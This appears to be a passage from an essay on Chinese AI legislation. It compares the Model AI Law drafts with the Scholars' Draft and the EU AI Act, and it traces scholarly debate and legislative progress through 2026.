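The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the Chinese law firm Guantao, the Act bans AI with unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk and limited-risk systems, and adds no restrictions for minimal-risk systems. The requirements cover areas such as data quality, transparency, safety and record-keeping. Article 1 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also provides for separate rules on general-purpose models.

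By the end of 2025 the Act had entered its main implementation stage, according to *互联网法治研究报告(2025年)* (2025), a review of internet law by 中国信息通信研究院, where Cheng Ying works. Fudan University describes a 2025 EU proposal, the Digital Omnibus, that would relax limits on using data to train models.

Unlike the EU AI Act, version 1.0 of the Model AI Law has no list of prohibited uses, as the lawyer Hunter Dorwart points out in Webster's collection, so the regulator could in principle issue a permit for any product on the negative list. Its duties for foundation models apply to all of them, whereas Cheng writes that the EU concentrates on general-purpose models with "systemic" risk. This makes the Chinese draft harder on small developers.

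The draft also intervenes earlier than the EU Act. Han notes that the Act applies when a system is placed on the market or put into service, while the Model AI Law requires a permit before research on a listed product begins. Han supports regulating the whole process but would exempt pure scientific research, because university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out duties such as risk assessment. Version 1.0 has no such exemption, and version 2.0 still requires permits for listed research. Early control makes sense if an experiment could itself cause serious harm, but for most academic work a permit at release would be enough.

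## How scholars and lawmakers have received the draft

The negative list drew the most criticism in 2023, but commentators also questioned the proposed regulator, the draft's fit with data law and its choice of risks. Chinese scholars have since disagreed about whether the country needs a single AI law.

### One regulator or several

DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, which Webster introduced, contains five responses to version 1.0. In one of them, Mingli Shi doubts that a National AI Office would by itself solve the problem Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water", in which several bodies claim authority over the same subject. Shi argues that the office would need explicit powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and that the law would also have to limit the authority of existing agencies.

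Zhou Hui uses the same image to argue for a single regulator. In his essay on version 2.0 in Yang and colleagues, he writes that having one responsible authority would avoid duplicate supervision. The authority's tasks would include making rules, organising standards for ethics and safety, and arranging monitoring, evaluation and audits.

Version 1.0 partly meets Shi's first condition, since the regulator can issue permits, demand outside audits and impose fines. Her second condition is harder to meet, and Zhou Hui does not explain which powers other agencies would give up. If a medical chatbot leaked patients' records, for example, the cyberspace, health and AI authorities could all have reason to investigate. Qiheng Chen adds that lawmakers cannot draw a clear boundary until they know which harms from AI are not covered by existing laws.

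The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposes a national coordination mechanism and leaves supervision to the existing ministries instead of creating a new regulator (Articles 58 to 60). This would be easier to set up, but companies would still answer to several authorities. Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, recommends leaving room in the law for later changes to these institutions. Ten government bodies jointly issued the ethics review rules of April 2026, so responsibility for AI remains divided in practice.

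### Data law and present problems

Hunter Dorwart asked how the draft would fit with China's data protection law. Some of the overlap is easy to manage. A company that already keeps records of its data processing and assesses the impact on individuals could extend that work to AI.

The roles in the two laws are harder to match. The Personal Information Protection Law has rules for "entrusted processors", which handle data on another organisation's behalf, while the Model AI Law separates developers, providers and users. If a hospital hires a software company to run an AI system on patient records, the company might be an entrusted processor under the first law and a provider under the second. Their contract would have to settle who pays for a mistake. Dorwart also expected filing requirements and security assessments to overlap.

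He pointed out that the data law already had rules on automated decisions that harm individuals, but to his knowledge nobody had enforced them. A similar right in an AI law would therefore achieve little unless the new regulator was more active.

Version 2.0 would reduce one conflict by relaxing data protection. Zhou Hui's essay suggests easing developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models. This would give developers more training data but leave the people whose information they use less protected.

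Johanna Costigan praised version 1.0 for addressing problems that AI already causes. She contrasted it with two open letters, one signed by Elon Musk calling for a pause in AI development and one signed by Sam Altman about the risks of AI. In her view, such letters use worst-case scenarios to draw attention away from current harms. However, she thought the draft might make AI development more transparent to the party-state but not to the public.

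Jason Zhou instead saw the draft's provisions on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were beginning to share concerns about the most advanced systems. The draft supports both readings. A duty to let humans take over is useful today for a car that misreads a road sign, and it would also matter later for a much more autonomous system.

### How the Scholars' Draft differs

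Article 3 of the Scholars' Draft requires AI development to put people first, respect personal freedom and dignity, and promote well-being. It also requires developers, providers and users to prevent and control ethical risks. Zhang Linghan explains that the drafters put ethics ahead of all other principles to stress its role in guiding the industry (Yang and colleagues). Zhou Hui's list of the principles in version 2.0 of the Model Law begins instead with governance and human autonomy.

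The penalties might create a duty, although the order of the articles does not. Article 82 of the Scholars' Draft covers any violation of the law, whereas the general fines in version 1.0 do not cover its principles. A regulator could therefore try to fine a company for breaching the ethics principle. This would give the principle more force, but companies could not easily predict what "dignity" required. Article 42 is more concrete, requiring a company to assess its risks before releasing a product, including whether it has carried out any ethics review that the law requires.

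**"Critical AI" in place of a permit list.** Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use;
- other cases that laws and regulations specify.

A provider has seven working days to register after the authorities notify it that its system is critical (Article 53). Developers and providers must set up a safety department, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year, tell users about risks they find and prepare an emergency plan. These rules do not require a permit before research begins.

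A hospital system that reads scans would probably count as critical because it affects patients' lives, even if nobody attacks or misuses it. This closes the gap in the second test for version 1.0's negative list. However, a dangerous system could already be in use when the authorities identify it. The risk assessment before release reduces this danger, but the company may do the assessment itself.

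The Scholars' Draft keeps some licensing requirements. Article 49 preserves any licence that other laws require, and Article 75 requires licences for road tests of self-driving vehicles. Article 95 excludes free, open-source AI from the whole law, so a powerful foundation model could meet the definition of critical AI and still be exempt from every duty if its developer released it as free, open-source software.

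Chapter III sets out individual rights, including those concerning equality, information, privacy, explanation, complaints and workers. Article 35 is especially important for someone refused a bank loan because of an AI assessment. It covers anyone whose interests an AI service may significantly affect, so the applicant would not have to prove that they were a "user". They could demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and, unlike under version 1.0, ask for a new decision with human involvement. If the provider refused, they could sue (Article 40).

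Article 37 bars employers from dismissing or punishing workers solely on the basis of AI. It would not help someone whose employer replaced their whole department with software, since a manager would have made that decision.

Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law later added clauses on users' rights. The team may have added them in response to the Scholars' Draft, but Zhou and colleagues, who describe the change, do not say so.

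### A cautious draft and a flexible rival

Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as more flexible and more favourable to innovation. They base the contrast mainly on the single regulator and the negative list. They also cite the liability rules in the Scholars' Draft, which require the provider of a critical system to prove that it was not at fault but apply a lighter, fault-based rule to ordinary AI.

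All five helped write version 3.0, so this is not an outside assessment. Any bias would be expected to favour the Model AI Law, however, and they describe its rival more warmly.

The contrast between the two drafts is somewhat overstated. Version 2.0 exempted small services from filing and proposed tax credits for spending on safety, while the Scholars' Draft allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, compared with 4% in version 1.0. The drafts differ most clearly in when the state intervenes. Under version 2.0, it intervenes before work on a listed product begins, and under the Scholars' Draft, after the authorities have identified a system as critical.

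Although Wang and colleagues drafted a comprehensive bill, they recommend a surprisingly cautious, phased approach rather than simply passing either text. Courts and regulators would first adapt existing law, local governments would test new rules, and the legislature would pass small laws for urgent problems while it develops a general one.

### The 2026 debate over whether and how to legislate

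In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on trust as the purpose of AI law, Wang Yi (2026) describes several positions on how to legislate for AI. Zhou Hui supports a comprehensive law. Zhang Linghan prefers a statute of general provisions. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), she argued that it should aim to promote development and leave lawmakers to fill in the system gradually. Others would amend existing branches of law. Zhou Hanhua, who worked on the failed 2005 draft on personal information, wants "small, fast and flexible" lower-ranking rules to come first.

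Like Zhou Hui, Wang Yi works at the CASS Institute of Law and wants a dedicated AI law. Wang argues in an article that separate laws for each field would overlap and define the same terms differently. But Wang thinks the debate has stalled because scholars keep trying to decide how much weight to give efficiency, safety and innovation.

Wang Yi proposes making trust the purpose of the law. Without trust, companies spend heavily on isolating their data, users avoid new services, and regulators fall back on strict advance approval. Clear duties and remedies let people rely on a system even though some risk remains. Wang would therefore require understandable explanations, protection of data from collection to deletion, clear responsibility for each party, and regular assessments of how much people trust AI services.

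Wang Yi suggests measuring trust in companies through surveys, outside tests and complaints, and supervising highly trusted companies less strictly. But trust is a useful aim only if it is deserved, and a popular company could receive less scrutiny even if its product had a serious fault that users had not noticed. Outside safety tests would therefore need to count for more than surveys.

Wang Yi's article also departs from the Model AI Law by proposing high, medium and low risk grades, with compulsory filing for high-risk systems. Zhou Hui rejected grading in his 2024 essay. The two scholars work at the same institute and disagree about the draft's main regulatory tool, so the Model AI Law is not a settled position of the institute or of CASS.

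Lin Huanmin criticizes risk-based regulation in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), arguing that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing them can mean allowing harm to happen. Lin proposes building ethics into research and giving people new rights where companies use AI.

Sun Xiaoxia, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, takes the criticism further in *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (*Twenty-First Century*, 2026), where he objects to laws built around lists of risks. He does not discuss the Model AI Law, and the lists he objects to contain dangers, such as bias or job losses, not products that need a permit.

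Sun separates what a system can do from how well it understands and judges. He sees danger when these abilities do not match each other or the task. A system that acts quickly but judges poorly may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. He wants the law to consider a system's abilities and stage of development as well as its field of use. Courts and schools would put human judgement before efficiency, and medical and driving systems would have to meet strict standards for both ability and judgement. Media and industry could put efficiency first, within limits such as copyright and labour protection.

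This could improve a negative list, because two products with the same name may differ greatly in reliability. But Sun admits that experts struggle to tell when a system has reached sufficient intelligence. He proposes reasoning, explanation, transfer of knowledge to new fields and self-correction as measures, and a regulator would need tests for all four. His complaint that people imagine every risk arriving at once is weaker, because a law can prepare for many risks without assuming that they will all happen together.

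The title of Chen Jidong's *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (2026) raises a different worry, that an AI law might be out of date almost as soon as it passes. Wang Yi, drawing on a 2025 article by Zhou Hui, would address this by putting principles in the statute and letting regulators update the technical standards. Such a law would last longer, but it would give regulators more power and companies less certainty about what the rules will be in a few years.

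### Where legislation stands

Wang and colleagues report that the State Council kept an AI law in its 2024 work plan. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for that year was vaguer, listing projects related to the "healthy development" of AI for preparatory work. That wording could cover one general law or changes to several existing ones. In August 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology confirmed that the draft AI law was on the State Council's agenda.

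AI legislation also appeared in the NPC's plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500.

The legislature has so far acted only on a smaller scale, adding Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The article requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. But the article gives later AI rules a basis in national law, which partly answers Zhou Hui's complaint that existing rules rank too low.

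China showed signs of greater urgency in mid-2026. Sun wrote in June that China had made clear it would move forward with drafting a law, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up legislation on AI governance. The article introduced an interview with Zhi Zhenfeng, another scholar at the CASS Institute of Law, and Dai Xin of Peking University.

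The Standing Committee produced no such law in its next sessions. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no general AI bill at the August session, though lawmakers did review changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law that include a chapter on autonomous vehicles. On 6 November they ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those they adopted. Officials may be working on an unpublished text, but as of early December 2026 they have published no draft to compare with the Model AI Law.

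### Has the draft influenced official law?

A reasonable test of whether the Model AI Law influenced an official text is whether one of the draft's distinctive provisions later appears in that text and there is evidence that officials took it from the draft. Such evidence could be an official explanation that cites the draft or a record of lawmakers discussing it.

Similarity alone does not prove that one team of drafters copied another, because both can follow the same older laws. For example, version 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft set the same fines for companies that refuse to correct an ordinary violation and for the staff responsible.

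Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law fails the first part of the test because its support for innovation, ethics and safety is common in Chinese AI policy, and it contains neither a negative list nor a single AI regulator. The ethics review rules of April 2026 share only common principles with version 1.0, and their official explanation does not mention it. The planned chapter on autonomous vehicles is closer in subject to the Scholars' Draft, which has an article on them, but this is not evidence of influence either, because such vehicles are an obvious subject for a road safety law.

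When version 2.0 came out, the state-run Global Times reported that experts saw it as a sign of China's efforts to promote AI innovation. This favourable coverage does not show that lawmakers used the draft.

The Model AI Law has therefore not yet been shown to have influenced official legislation. Its drafters may still have influenced officials in private, and a published government bill would allow a better comparison. The strongest signs of influence would be a permit requirement before research begins, special zones for AI governance and tax credits for spending on AI safety. If any of these appeared in an official draft, it would still be necessary to find out where the officials got it.
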